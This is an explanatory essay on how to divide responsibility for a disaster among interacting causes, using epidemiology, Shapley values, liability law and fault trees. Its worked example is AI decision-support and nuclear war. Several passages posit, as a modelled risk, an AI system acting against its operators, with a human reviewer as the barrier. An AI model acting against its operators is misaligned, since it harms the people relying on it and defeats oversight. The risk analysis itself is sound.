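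Klebe and colleagues also refuse to divide the interaction between asbestos and smoking. Asbestos seems to help lung cells take up the carcinogens in smoke, and smoke makes it harder for the lungs to clear the fibres, so they see the cancer as a single result of both acting together.

Interaction also means that the same cause can add very different amounts of risk in different settings. In Hammond's figures, asbestos added 47 deaths per 100,000 man-years among men who did not smoke and 479 among men who did. Rothman and Greenland make the general point that the strength of a cause depends on how common the causes it interacts with are, and can change over time while the biology stays the same. Similarly, a military AI decision-support system that adds almost nothing to the risk of war in a decade of good relations could add a great deal in a decade of crises, even if its code did not change.

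An attributable fraction describes a group and is hard to apply to a single case. Klebe and colleagues report that no feature of a tumour clearly shows whether asbestos helped to cause it. Lawyers have often reasoned that a relative risk of 2 (an attributable fraction of 50%) makes it as likely as not that the exposure caused a given person's disease. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland rejects this inference, partly because the usual calculation gives the excess fraction, which can miss cases that the exposure merely hastened. The etiologic fraction includes those cases.

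### Wholly genetic and wholly environmental

Phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder that can cause severe intellectual disability. A child develops the disability only with both the relevant genes and a diet high in phenylalanine, a component of most protein. Changing the child's diet prevents the disability, and changing the genes would too, if doctors could do it. The attributable fraction is therefore 100% for genes and 100% for diet.

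Most people nevertheless think of phenylketonuria, which is treated through diet, as a genetic disease. Pearce and Vandenbroucke explain that this is because almost everyone eats a high-phenylalanine diet and very few people have the genes, so the genes account for virtually all the variation between people.

Rothman and Greenland make the same point with an example about chickens. Some strains develop yellow shanks, but only if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in just one of them and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white corn, and concludes that the trait comes from diet. Both farmers have observed their own flocks correctly, but Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to allocate part of the causation to genes and part to diet.

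Researchers could make a similar mistake with AI. If every nuclear-armed state installed much the same decision-support system, a researcher comparing those states would find that the ones with more crises came closer to war, and might conclude that AI made no difference. The system could still be one of the causes in most of those cases. If instead crises were constant and only a few states had such systems, AI would look like the whole explanation.

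### The worked example adds up to 230%

The same calculation works for the three-route disaster. An assessor removes one factor at a time and leaves the others in place.

| Factor removed | Routes blocked | Risk left | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Autonomous and joint | 3 in 1,000 | 70% |
| Political crisis | Joint and no-AI | 2 in 1,000 | 80% |
| Human error | Joint and no-AI | 2 in 1,000 | 80% |

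The three fractions sum to 230% because each disaster counts once for every cause it would not have happened without. The 2 disasters from the autonomous route count once, the 3 from the no-AI route count twice, and the 5 from the joint route count three times, which makes 23 attributions for 10 disasters. AI's fraction rises from 20% under the direct-cause rule to 70% here, and the whole increase comes from the joint route.

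Adding the fractions does not give the effect of removing several factors. Removing both AI and crises in the example cuts the risk to zero, a reduction of 100%, not 150%. The reduction from each step also depends on the order. Preventing all crises removes 8 in 1,000 if it comes first, but only 3 in 1,000 if it comes after removing AI, because removing AI has already eliminated the joint route.

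The two uses of the method differ greatly in their evidence. Hammond and colleagues counted deaths among thousands of men with and without each exposure. There are no such counts for nuclear war with and without AI decision-support, so an assessor has to estimate both the total risk and the risk that would remain without the AI. The worked example uses invented figures of 10 and 3, and real estimates would be less exact.

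### Toby Ord's risk factors

Researchers who measure the global burden of disease divide ill health among diseases such as cancer, and they also ask how much of it would disappear without smoking. Ord borrowed the second kind of question for *The Precipice*, to measure how much a risk factor adds to the chance of an existential catastrophe. The opposite of a risk factor is a security factor, which lowers that chance, as the EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* explains. Ord measures a factor's contribution by subtraction:

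**Contribution = total existential risk as things stand − total existential risk with the factor at its minimum**

Dividing Ord's measure by the current total risk gives the attributable fraction used in epidemiology, so the two are the same measure in different units. In the worked example, AI contributes 7 in 1,000.

Ord's main example is war between great powers. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a 2020 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he imagines pressing a button that rules out such a war for a century. He guesses this would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. His total estimate is one in six, so a tenth of it is about one in 60, far more than he assigns to asteroids, although an asteroid could destroy humanity by itself and most wars could not. Ord has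 since written that Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to war than anyone had anticipated when he was writing *The Precipice*.

Ord accepts that these contributions overlap and need not sum to the total. He is more worried that almost anything good for society, such as better education, could count as a security factor, and that people who care about existential risk might drift into popular causes where they add little. He also doubts many stories in which two disasters combine, because two independent disasters that each have a 1 in 100 chance have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening.

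That last doubt also applies to the joint route. A crisis, an error and a rushed decision have to coincide, and if each were rare and independent, the route would add very little to the risk. It becomes a serious danger only if the causes are linked, for example because officers make more mistakes in a crisis or because a state under threat relies more on its AI system. Anyone claiming a large indirect role for AI therefore needs evidence of such links as well as a plausible story.

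*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* proposes some ways AI could contribute to such disasters. If states come to believe that they are in an AI arms race, they may cooperate less, skimp on safety and become more likely to fight. This argument doesn't depend on systems more advanced than those of 2022. However, the paper deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits, so it can't supply the figure in Ord's formula. If AI also prevents some catastrophes, removing it would bring those back, so they have to be subtracted to find its contribution.

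80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* describes how competition over AI may raise tension between states, and how that tension may in turn push them to neglect safety while developing AI. A catastrophe that began this way would count in full under both AI and international tension.

### Are risks and risk factors different things?

Ord's terms "existential risk" and "existential risk factor" suggest two kinds of danger. The forum post *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* argues that there may be no real difference. If a war makes extinction more likely, then extinction also makes it more likely that there was a war. Both statements mean only that war and extinction occur together more often than they would by chance, so we cannot tell from the probabilities which is the risk and which is the factor.

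In one example from the post, a pandemic has already killed much of humanity when a war causes the permanent collapse of civilisation. People usually call pandemics risks and wars risk factors, but here the war came last, so the labels would have to be swapped.

A reply beneath the post answers the argument from probability with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's view that causation depends on what would change if someone intervened. A storm is more likely when a barometer is falling, but breaking the barometer does not stop the storm. Ord's formula compares the world as it is with a world in which someone has changed one thing, so the symmetry that the post describes does not apply to it.

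This reply does not resolve the problem raised by the pandemic example. If the collapse needed both the pandemic and the war, removing either would have prevented it, so Ord's formula gives them equal credit. Ord would probably not mind, since he says the measure is meant to compare risks and risk factors on the same scale. The remaining distinction is practical. According to the reply, someone working on biological threats treats great-power conflict as an outside factor, while someone trying to prevent a war between India and Pakistan treats bioterrorism as one.

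On this view, an assessor does not have to separate "AI risk" (the autonomous route) from "AI as a risk factor" (the joint route), because neither route would exist without AI. Reporting the two figures separately is still sensible, because measures that stop an AI system from acting against its operators might do nothing to help an officer who has five minutes to decide.

### When every field claims the same disaster

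Critics of this way of counting can point to a dispute over cancer. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health wrote an unpublished paper proposing that workplace exposures caused as much as 40% of cancer. Some opponents replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for most cancer, so little could be due to the workplace. Rothman and Greenland call that reply fallacious because a single case can require both a workplace exposure and smoking, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. The 40% estimate could still be wrong for other reasons.

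Anyone who wants a large number for their own field can therefore easily get one. In the worked example, AI researchers could correctly report that AI accounts for 70% of the danger, and specialists in diplomacy and in human error could each correctly report 80%. A politician who heard only the AI researchers might think that the other causes shared the remaining 30%.

A broad definition inflates the figure further. Levine notes that if being over 15 counts as a risk factor for breast cancer, its attributable fraction approaches 100%, which is no help in understanding the cause. "AI" can be defined at least as broadly. An assessor who counts only the system that recommended a launch might get 70%. One who also counts any machine learning in the satellites, radar and news feeds that fuelled the crisis could push the fraction towards 100% without learning anything new about the danger.

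Levine cites the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who argued in 1978 that dividing causation into quantities is meaningless when several forces act together. Others object to the assumption that causes sum to 100%, which the epidemiologist Nancy Krieger considers a fallacy. *The causal pie model* allows the total to exceed 100%. In the example of the electric light, five things are each necessary, so the system contains "500% causality".

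Defenders of the attributable fraction reply that it is a counterfactual comparison, not a share of a total. *Unraveling Causality* distinguishes such comparisons, which tell us what would happen if something changed, from the sufficient-cause model, which explains why something happened. On this reading, 70% means that removing AI, with everything else unchanged, would prevent seven disasters in ten. The 80% for human error describes the effect of removing human error instead, so the two figures can add up to more than 100%.

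The overlap can even help people trying to prevent disasters. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* discusses heart disease that results from smoking, inactivity and poor diet together, and treats the multiple causes as a chance to choose among several kinds of prevention. A government that cannot persuade its rivals to give up military AI may still be able to prevent the joint route by reducing crises or training officers better.

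Levine accepts that an attributable fraction can be read as the share of cases that removing the exposure would prevent, but thinks that people usually apply this reading too loosely. The calculation assumes that the risk among exposed people falls at once to that of unexposed people while nothing else changes, and often no available measure would do that. In Levine's example, better eating habits, liposuction and a famine would all reduce obesity but have very different effects on how many people die, so a single attributable fraction cannot describe all three.

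"Removing AI" is just as vague. In the joint route, it could mean that a state scraps the decision-support system, keeps it but requires a twenty-minute wait, or bans only its recommendations and still lets it sort sensor data. The 70% figure is correct only for a measure that blocks both the autonomous and the joint routes and opens no new one. A compulsory wait might block only the joint route, which would prevent five disasters in ten.

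## Dividing responsibility into shares that add up to 100 per cent

Suppose the disaster in the worked example would cost $10 billion, and three parties set up a fund to cover it, each paying for one of its causes. If they set their payments by the attributable fractions, the party covering AI owes $7 billion and the parties covering political crises and human error owe $8 billion each, so the fund would collect $23 billion for a $10 billion loss.

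Governments splitting a safety budget, insurers who each cover one cause, and courts awarding damages all need shares that add up to 100%, because a budget or a loss cannot be divided into shares totalling 230%. Price and MacNicoll (2015), in *Multiple Interacting Risk Factors*, identify the same need in public health, in government programmes that compensate injured people, and in litigation. Chen and Lee (2018), in *Attributing diseases to multiple pathways*, say that fractions totalling more than 100% make no sense and need correcting.

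Shares also help where the but-for test assigns too little responsibility. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) prefers shares because the but-for comparison gives paradoxical results when several people contribute to one outcome. If an AI warning system and a human analyst independently raise the same false alarm, and either alarm alone would have started the war, the but-for test assigns no responsibility to either, while an equal division assigns half to each.

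### Removing the causes one at a time

In 1995 the epidemiologists Eide and Gefeller proposed removing the causes one after another and crediting each with only the extra reduction it brings. The result is a sequential attributable fraction. For two causes, A and B, with A removed first:

**Sequential fraction for B = fraction removed by A and B together − fraction removed by A alone**

*Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* uses chronic cough as an example. Removing smoking would eliminate 41.2% of cases, and removing both smoking and dust at work would eliminate 51.2%. If smoking is removed first, dust is assigned the remaining 10.0%. The fractions always add up to the combined fraction, because each one counts only the additional cases eliminated at that step.

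In the worked example, AI's share is 70% if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed last, when only the autonomous route is left. These happen to be the figures that the but-for test and the direct-cause rule gave. The table shows how much risk, per 1,000, each removal eliminates in each of the six possible orders.

| Order of removal | AI | Political crisis | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|
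| AI, crisis, error | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| AI, error, crisis | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Crisis, AI, error | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Crisis, error, AI | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Error, AI, crisis | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Error, crisis, AI | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| **Average** | **3.67** | **3.17** | **3.17** |

Sometimes circumstances determine the order in which causes are removed. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* suggests sequential fractions for health programmes that introduce measures one at a time. Similarly, a government that has already eliminated its officers' errors and is deciding whether to scrap its AI system should expect scrapping it to remove 2 in 1,000, however much the system contributed before those errors were eliminated.

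When nobody has planned a sequence, the assessor must choose one. Eide and Gefeller suggested starting with the cause that has the largest fraction by itself. That would be crises or human error, so AI's share would be 20%. An assessor who went by dates might start with AI, because the state bought the system before the crisis began. AI's share would then be 70%.

The causes can also affect each other. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, note that a better diet prevents some strokes directly and also lowers blood pressure, which leaves fewer strokes for blood pressure treatment to prevent. Many calculations omit that second effect. If rivalry over military AI makes political crises more common, a world without AI would also have fewer crises, and the table would understate the effect of removing AI. Ferguson and colleagues add that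 "removal" strictly means a world in which the factor was always absent, which is quite different from a government switching a system off.

### Averaging over every order

Eide and Gefeller's way around the choice of order was to take the average over all of them. In the worked example this gives AI 3.67 out of 10, and crises and human error 3.17 each. (The exact figures are 3⅔, 3⅙ and 3⅙, which add up to 10.)

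Splitting each route equally among its causes gives the same figures. Removing any one cause blocks the whole route, so whichever cause is removed first is assigned the whole route. In the joint route, AI, the crisis and the error are each removed first in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the 5.

| Route | Risk | AI | Political crisis | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
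| Joint | 5 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| No-AI | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **10** | **3.67** | **3.17** | **3.17** |

Game theorists had already reached the same rule. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed that players who earn something together should each receive the average of what they add, taken over every order in which the team could assemble. For disasters, the players are causes and what they produce is risk. Adding AI to a world with no crises or errors creates a risk of 2 in 1,000, and adding it to a world that already has both creates 7 in 1,000. These are the figures from the removal table in reverse, so the average over all orders is again 3.67. A factor's average attributable fraction is therefore its Shapley share.

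The number of orders grows quickly with the number of causes, and ten causes can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals for cohort and case-control studies* (Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues, 2016) therefore averages over a random sample of orders.

Kargin (2003), in *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value*, describes how Land and Gefeller applied the Shapley value to heart attacks. Without smoking and three kinds of abnormal cholesterol, the rate of heart attacks would be 77% lower. The Shapley value assigns 41 points of that reduction to LDL cholesterol, 21 to smoking, and 8 and 7 to the other two kinds of cholesterol. Kargin also measured how much each factor's contribution varies with the order in which the factors are considered, and found a standard deviation of about 12 points for LDL and 11 for smoking. The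 same calculation for the worked example gives AI a standard deviation of 2.4 around its share of 3.67. For crises and for human error, the standard deviation is 3.6, which is larger than the share of either.

Splitting interactions equally is one choice of weights. Price and MacNicoll show that the game-theory answer does this when the measure is relative or attributable risk, and they also discuss weights proportional to the risk from each factor. The choice greatly changes the shares for the insulation workers in Hammond's study. Of 602 lung cancer deaths among men with both exposures, 432 needed smoking and asbestos together. Splitting those 432 deaths equally makes smoking's share of the total 54% and asbestos's 44%. Splitting them in proportion to the deaths each exposure causes alone (112 for smoking and 47 for asbestos) makes the shares 69% and 29%.

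Proportional weights work badly in the worked example, where AI alone causes 2 disasters and a crisis alone or an error alone causes none. AI would take the whole joint route, raising its share to 7 out of 10, and the no-AI route could not be divided at all.

Chen and Lee offer a different rule for lawsuits. If an exposure and some other condition combined to cause a disease, they attribute half the case to the exposure. If the exposure also brought about the other condition, they attribute the whole case to it. They describe the half as the probability that the exposure was involved, but in their model these cases need both causes, so the exposure was certainly involved, and the half is better understood as a way of splitting responsibility. Under this rule, an AI system that misled the officer would be responsible for more of the war than one that only hurried him. That seems reasonable,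 but it also shows how much the answer depends on who wrote the rule.

### Degree of responsibility

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, wanted to express the idea that someone who votes for the winner of an 11–0 election is less responsible for the victory than someone who votes for the winner of a 6–5 election. Their measure is:

**Degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)**

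Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the factor. Anything that is not a cause scores 0.

In the 6–5 election, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so k is 0 and each winning voter's degree of responsibility is 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. At 1001–0 it is 1/501.

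Degrees of responsibility are not shares, because they need not add up to 1. They add up to 6 in the close election and to about 1.8 in the unanimous one, whereas Shapley shares would be 1/6 for each winning voter in the close election and 1/11 in the unanimous one. The total can also be less than 1. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits it first, Billy's throw is not a cause of the bottle breaking, so he scores 0. Suzy scores only 1/2, because without her throw the bottle would still have broken unless Billy had also held back. Halpern later wrote that degree of responsibility "does not act like probability at all".

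In a disaster on the joint route, AI, the crisis and the error were each decisive, so each has a degree of 1 and the total is 3. Averaged over all ten disasters in the worked example, AI's degree is 0.7 and the other two causes' are 0.8 each. These averages equal the attributable fractions because no disaster in the example is overdetermined. The two measures differ only when causes duplicate each other. If ten companies' warning systems raise the same false alarm, and any one alarm would have prompted a launch, each company has a degree of 1/10. A careless company's degree therefore falls as other companies become equally careless, so a safety rule based on this measure would create a strange incentive.

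Chockler and Halpern do not claim to measure moral responsibility. Their formula leaves out intentions and the alternatives that people had.

### Proportionate liability

Courts that apply proportionate liability make each defendant pay only for their own percentage of the fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with joint and several liability, under which the victim can collect the whole award from any defendant who was at fault. Suppose a victim who was 1% at fault has lost $100,000, and the two defendants were 1% and 98% at fault. The defendant who was 1% at fault owes $1,000 under proportionate liability, but may have to pay $99,000 under joint and several liability. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies the proportionate approach to one area of AI, discrimination cases that involve automated decisions.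 From January 2027, courts must divide fault in these cases between developers and deployers according to their "relative fault".

Joint and several liability resembles the but-for test in that each defendant is liable for the whole loss, but the victim can collect only once. A court can therefore compensate victims without first deciding the shares, although the defendants may then argue about the shares among themselves.

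### Krieger's objection

The social epidemiologist Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, argues that the causes of ill health cannot be made to add up to 100%. When several factors contribute to the same cases, their contributions must total more. She starts from the usual formula for the attributable fraction. If 30% of cases had the exposure, a relative risk of 3 gives a fraction of 20%, and a relative risk of 2 gives 15%. Each calculation covers one factor, so nothing limits the total to 100%.

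The shares don't always add up to more than 100%, because a list that omits important causes can easily total less. This makes a total of exactly 100% more misleading, since overlaps between causes raise the sum while omissions lower it, and the two effects can cancel out.

Her main example is a table that the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto published in 1981. The US government had commissioned it to help set priorities for the "War on Cancer".

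| Factor | Best estimate (% of US cancer deaths) | Acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Diet | 35 | 10–70 |
| Tobacco | 30 | 25–40 |
| Infection | 10? | 1–? |
| Reproductive and sexual behaviour | 7 | 1–13 |
| Occupation | 4 | 2–8 |
| Alcohol | 3 | 2–4 |
| Geophysical factors | 3 | 2–4 |
| Pollution | 2 | <1–5 |
| Medicines and medical procedures | 1 | 0.5–3 |
| Food additives | <1 | −5 to 2 |
| Industrial products | <1 | <1–2 |
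| Unknown | ? | ? |

Doll and Peto's best estimates add up to 97%, if each "<1" counts as 1. They knew the total was close to 100% only by accident. They wrote that a "neat balance sheet" would be inappropriate when causes interact, but decided to ignore the problem because they thought each separate method of prevention would avert only a small proportion of deaths. They hoped nobody would add the figures together, but according to Krieger, scientists and journalists have done so ever since.

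Peto published a revised version in 1985 with almost identical estimates, but he added a total of "200 or more". He explained in a note that one cancer can have two or more causes, that the true total would probably turn out to be far above 200 as knowledge improved, and that the listed figures added up to about 100 by coincidence. The superforecasters' separate medians in the 2022 tournament also happened to add up to roughly their total, which could mislead readers in the same way.

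Krieger also complains that researchers confuse explaining differences with explaining causes. In 2015 Tomasetti and Vogelstein compared cancers of different organs and found a correlation of 0.81 between lifetime risk and the number of stem cell divisions in the organ. Squaring that gives about 0.65, and they concluded that two thirds of the variation was due to bad luck and a third to environment or inheritance. Weinberg and Zaykin responded by imagining that the whole population is exposed to a chemical that doubles the rate of every cancer in the study. The chemical would then cause half of all cases, but the correlation would not change, so the same reasoning would still attribute two thirds to luck.

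Krieger finds both errors in the County Health Rankings, which compare the health of American counties. The model she examined gave 40% of the weight to social and economic factors, 30% to health behaviours, 20% to clinical care and 10% to the physical environment. The designers based these weights on expert opinion, earlier studies and an analysis of how much each factor explained. But in a study that tried to validate the weights, the four factors together explained on average only 54% of the variation between counties within a state, ranging from 2.7% in Arizona to 87.2% in Wyoming. Krieger argues that, even by the rankings' own logic, the designers should have roughly halved the weights and added a large "unknown".

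She traces the habit to the long argument about nature and nurture, which the Victorian scientist Francis Galton treated as two separate things. Like Rothman and Greenland in their chicken example, she thinks nobody can separate them.

Her alternative is to estimate what a particular change would do. One study she cites estimated that a minimum wage of $15 an hour in New York City would have prevented 2,800 to 5,500 premature deaths, or 4% to 8% of the total. The researchers did not have to decide what share of those deaths was due to low pay. An assessor could likewise report what a compulsory wait before any launch would prevent, without estimating AI's share.

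### Splitting a bill and preventing a disaster

Doll and Peto's defence is that the overlap is small enough to ignore. That may be reasonable for some diseases, but not for deciding how much of a catastrophe to attribute to AI, which is difficult only because of the overlap. In the worked example, 8 of the 10 disasters have more than one cause.

A better reply to Krieger is that Shapley shares divide a total that people have already agreed on, as a restaurant bill might be split equally among people who ordered together, rather than describing nature. This is a good answer for a fund or an insurance pool, because the method is transparent, it gives the same result whatever order the causes are considered in, and no party pays for a disaster in which its cause played no part. *Shapley values an introductory example* argues more modestly that there is no mathematically correct way to assign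 credit, but that Shapley values have several sensible properties.

Shares can mislead people who use them to plan prevention, although Ferguson and colleagues suggested in 2016 that average fractions may help in deciding which risk factors to target. Removing AI eliminates either 7 or 2 in 1,000 of the risk, depending on which causes have already been removed, but never its share of 3.67. Shares can also rank causes differently from the effects of removing them. Here, AI has the largest share but the smallest effect when removed alone. Fuchs and Berger (2004), in *Quantifying The Proportion Of Cases Attributable To An Exposure*, add that average fractions do not represent the proportion of cases that an exposure caused. One comparison of methods judged the averages the most plausible, but Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* notes that no statistical test can show which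 approach is right.

Shares also depend on how finely the assessor divides the causes. Suppose "human error" in the worked example is really two errors, an officer's misreading and a supervisor's failure to check it, and that both are necessary. The joint route now has four causes and the no-AI route has three. AI's share falls from 3.67 to 3.25, and the two human errors together rise from 3.17 to 4.5. If instead human error stays whole and the AI in the joint route is two products, one that sorts sensor data and one that recommends a response, AI's share rises to 4.5. The danger and AI's attributable fraction of 70% are the same in all three versions. If payments were based on shares, an AI company could therefore pay less by identifying more human errors.

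| How the assessor lists the causes | AI's share |
|---|---|
| AI, crisis, human error | 37% |
| AI, crisis, two human errors | 33% |
| Two AI products, crisis, human error | 45% |

If everyone accepts the same broad groups, the obvious remedy is to agree on each group's share first and divide only within groups, which would keep AI's share at 37%. Courts already have to decide whether to group parties when an employer is liable for an employee's actions. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, which Nguyen and colleagues describe, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64% put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

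Removing a party from the list causes just as much difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to some harm. About 36% of those who passed the checks gave part of the fault to the AI system, which the law does not allow. The researchers then explained that the AI could not bear fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. In 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user or the victim. Part of that is rescaling, since removing one party raises everyone else's percentage, but in 27% of the cases the user or the victim ended up with a larger share than rescaling alone would give them.

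Three participants divided the fault for a leaked manuscript identically, with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. After the AI was removed from the list, they put the company's share at 55%, 47% and 30%.

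## Modelling the routes to disaster with fault trees

A government deciding whether to make its officers wait twenty minutes before any launch needs to know how likely a war is with and without the wait, not whether AI's share of a future war is 37% or 45%. On this view, an assessor should set out the ways a disaster could happen, estimate the probability of each step, and calculate how each proposed change would affect the total probability.

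Nuclear engineers have worked like this for half a century. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The analysts broke a reactor accident down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them into an estimate for the whole accident. They used diagrams called fault trees, which start from a disaster and work backwards to its possible causes. They also used event trees, which start from an initial event, such as a loss of coolant, and work forwards through what the safety systems and operators might do next.

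### The three routes as a tree

A fault tree starts with the top event, which is the disaster itself. In the worked example, an OR gate connects the disaster to three branches, any one of which is enough to cause it. The first branch is a single event, an AI system acting against its operators. The second has an AND gate, so it leads to disaster only if AI has shortened a decision, there is a political crisis and someone makes an error. The third also has an AND gate, but needs only a crisis and an error.

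A tree drawn this way would give the wrong answer. Engineers calculate risk from the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of events that are enough for the top event. If a crisis and an error are enough by themselves, AI is superfluous in the second branch, and the analyst's software would discard that branch along with its 5 in 1,000. To keep it, the analyst has to separate the errors that more time would catch from those that it would not, as with Rothman's causal pies. The minimal cut sets are then:

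- AI acts against its operators
- AI-shortened decision, crisis, catchable error
- crisis, uncatchable error

The invented probabilities below give the same totals as before.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI acts against its operators | 2 in 1,000 |
| AI has shortened the decision | 1 in 2 |
| Political crisis | 1 in 10 |
| Catchable error, given a crisis | 1 in 10 |
| Uncatchable error, given a crisis | 3 in 100 |

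Under an AND gate the analyst multiplies the probabilities, so the joint route has a probability of 1/2 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 5 in 1,000. Under the OR gate the analyst adds them, because the example excludes disasters that come about by two routes at once. The two AI events stay separate throughout. They have different probabilities and remedies, and the analyst doesn't have to group them as "AI" to do the calculation.

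The analyst can now test any proposal by changing the probabilities it would affect.

| Measure | Risk left, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Halve the chance that AI acts against its operators | 9 |
| Prevent a quarter of crises | 8 |
| Compulsory wait that restores the missing check nine times in ten | 5.5 |
| The wait, and a quarter fewer crises | 4.6 |

The wait provides most of the benefit here, although it does not reduce the risk from AI systems that act against their operators. The benefits in the last row overlap, as attributable fractions do.

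### Four importance measures

A large tree has too many events to test every possible change, so engineers compute importance measures, which measure how much each event matters to the total risk. Rausand's engineering lecture slides, *Component Importance*, define the four below. R is the current total risk, R₁ is the risk if the event were certain to happen, and R₀ is the risk if it could never happen.

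| Measure | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum | R₁ − R₀ | How far the risk moves as the event goes from impossible to certain |
| Fussell-Vesely | Risk from routes containing the event ÷ R | What part of the present risk involves the event |
| Risk reduction worth | R ÷ R₀ | By what factor the risk would fall if the event never happened |
| Risk achievement worth | R₁ ÷ R | By what factor the risk would rise if the event always happened |

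The Fussell-Vesely formula is an approximation that works well when routes rarely coincide. Rausand warns that textbooks sometimes define these measures differently, and some subtract 1 from the last two. The measures have the following values in the worked example.

| Event | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk reduction worth | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI acts against its operators | 0.99 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 100 |
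| AI has shortened the decision | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Political crisis | 0.08 | 0.8 | 5 | 8.2 |

Together, the two AI events have a Fussell-Vesely score of 0.7. This equals the sum of their separate scores, 0.2 and 0.5, only because no route contains both events. The 0.7 also equals AI's attributable fraction from the but-for test and, like that fraction, overlaps with the 0.8 for crises. Fussell-Vesely scores can therefore total more than 1, unlike Shapley shares.

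The match with the but-for test no longer holds when a disaster is overdetermined. Suppose two companies' warning systems each have a 1 in 10 chance of raising a false alarm, independently, and either alarm would start a war. War follows in 19 cases out of 100, and in one of those both alarms sound. The exact Fussell-Vesely score counts that case for both companies, because each alarm completed a route to war, and gives each company 0.53. Rausand also describes a fifth measure, criticality importance, which counts a failure only if the system would have worked without it. This measure leaves out the case where both alarms sound, so it gives each company 0.47. Fussell-Vesely therefore corresponds to the NESS test in the law of causation, and criticality importance to the but-for test.

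### A barrier that almost never fails

In the table above, an AI system acting against its operators ranks first by Birnbaum and risk achievement worth, and last by Fussell-Vesely and risk reduction worth. Karanta's *Importance measures for the dynamic flowgraph methodology* reports a similar reversal in a model of the control system for a nuclear reactor in space. With invented probabilities, fuel temperature ranked first by Fussell-Vesely and risk reduction worth, and the temperature sensor ranked first by Birnbaum and risk achievement worth.

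A smaller example makes the cause easier to see. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that an AI system attempts something disastrous, and the only barrier is a human reviewer, who fails to stop it 1 time in 1,000. A second route to the same disaster does not involve the reviewer and has a risk of 1 in 1,000.

| State of the barrier | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| As it is | 1.01 in 1,000 |
| Perfect | 1 in 1,000 |
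| Certain to fail | 11 in 1,000 |

The barrier's failures account for about 1% of the risk, so its Fussell-Vesely score is 0.01 and its risk reduction worth is only 1.01. But its risk achievement worth is about 11, because removing the reviewer would multiply the risk roughly elevenfold. The barrier's failures contribute little to the risk because they are rare. A manager who looked only at the first two figures might wrongly conclude that the reviewer hardly matters and cut the position to save money.

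The right measure depends on the purpose. Rausand recommends risk achievement worth for judging what would happen if someone removed a feature, and risk reduction worth for putting an upper limit on the benefit of an improvement. The actual benefit would be smaller because nobody can make a component perfect. For a realistic figure, Rausand suggests calculating the risk with the component improved to the best standard available, as the table of measures does with the nine-in-ten wait.

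Birnbaum's measure also ignores how likely the event is. AI acting against its operators scores 0.99 because nothing in the example stands between that event and the disaster, and it would score almost the same if it were a thousand times rarer. The measure is therefore useful for finding places that have no safeguard, but not for deciding how much to worry about them. Rausand notes that it can also save effort, because an analyst can begin with rough guesses, compute the measure, and then look for good data only on the events that have a large effect.

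### What the reactor safety committee advised

Nuclear regulators had to decide how much weight to give such rankings when considering which power plant equipment needed special treatment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to evaluate the measures, and the committee replied with a letter, *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000).

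The committee's first warning was that analysts usually compute importance for one component at a time, but a group of components can be important even if no single member is. Suppose two independent reviewers replace the single reviewer above, and each fails 1 time in 100. Removing one raises the total risk only from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000, but removing both raises it elevenfold. An assessor who considered the reviewers separately could therefore recommend removing both. Similarly, an assessor who scores twenty AI products one by one might find none worth regulating, even if together they were involved in much of the risk.

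Incomplete models also distort the rankings. The committee gave the example of plant assessments that dealt poorly with fires, human performance, or the periods when a reactor is shut down or running at low power. Three of the four measures are ratios that include the total risk, so an error anywhere in the tree changes the score of everything else.

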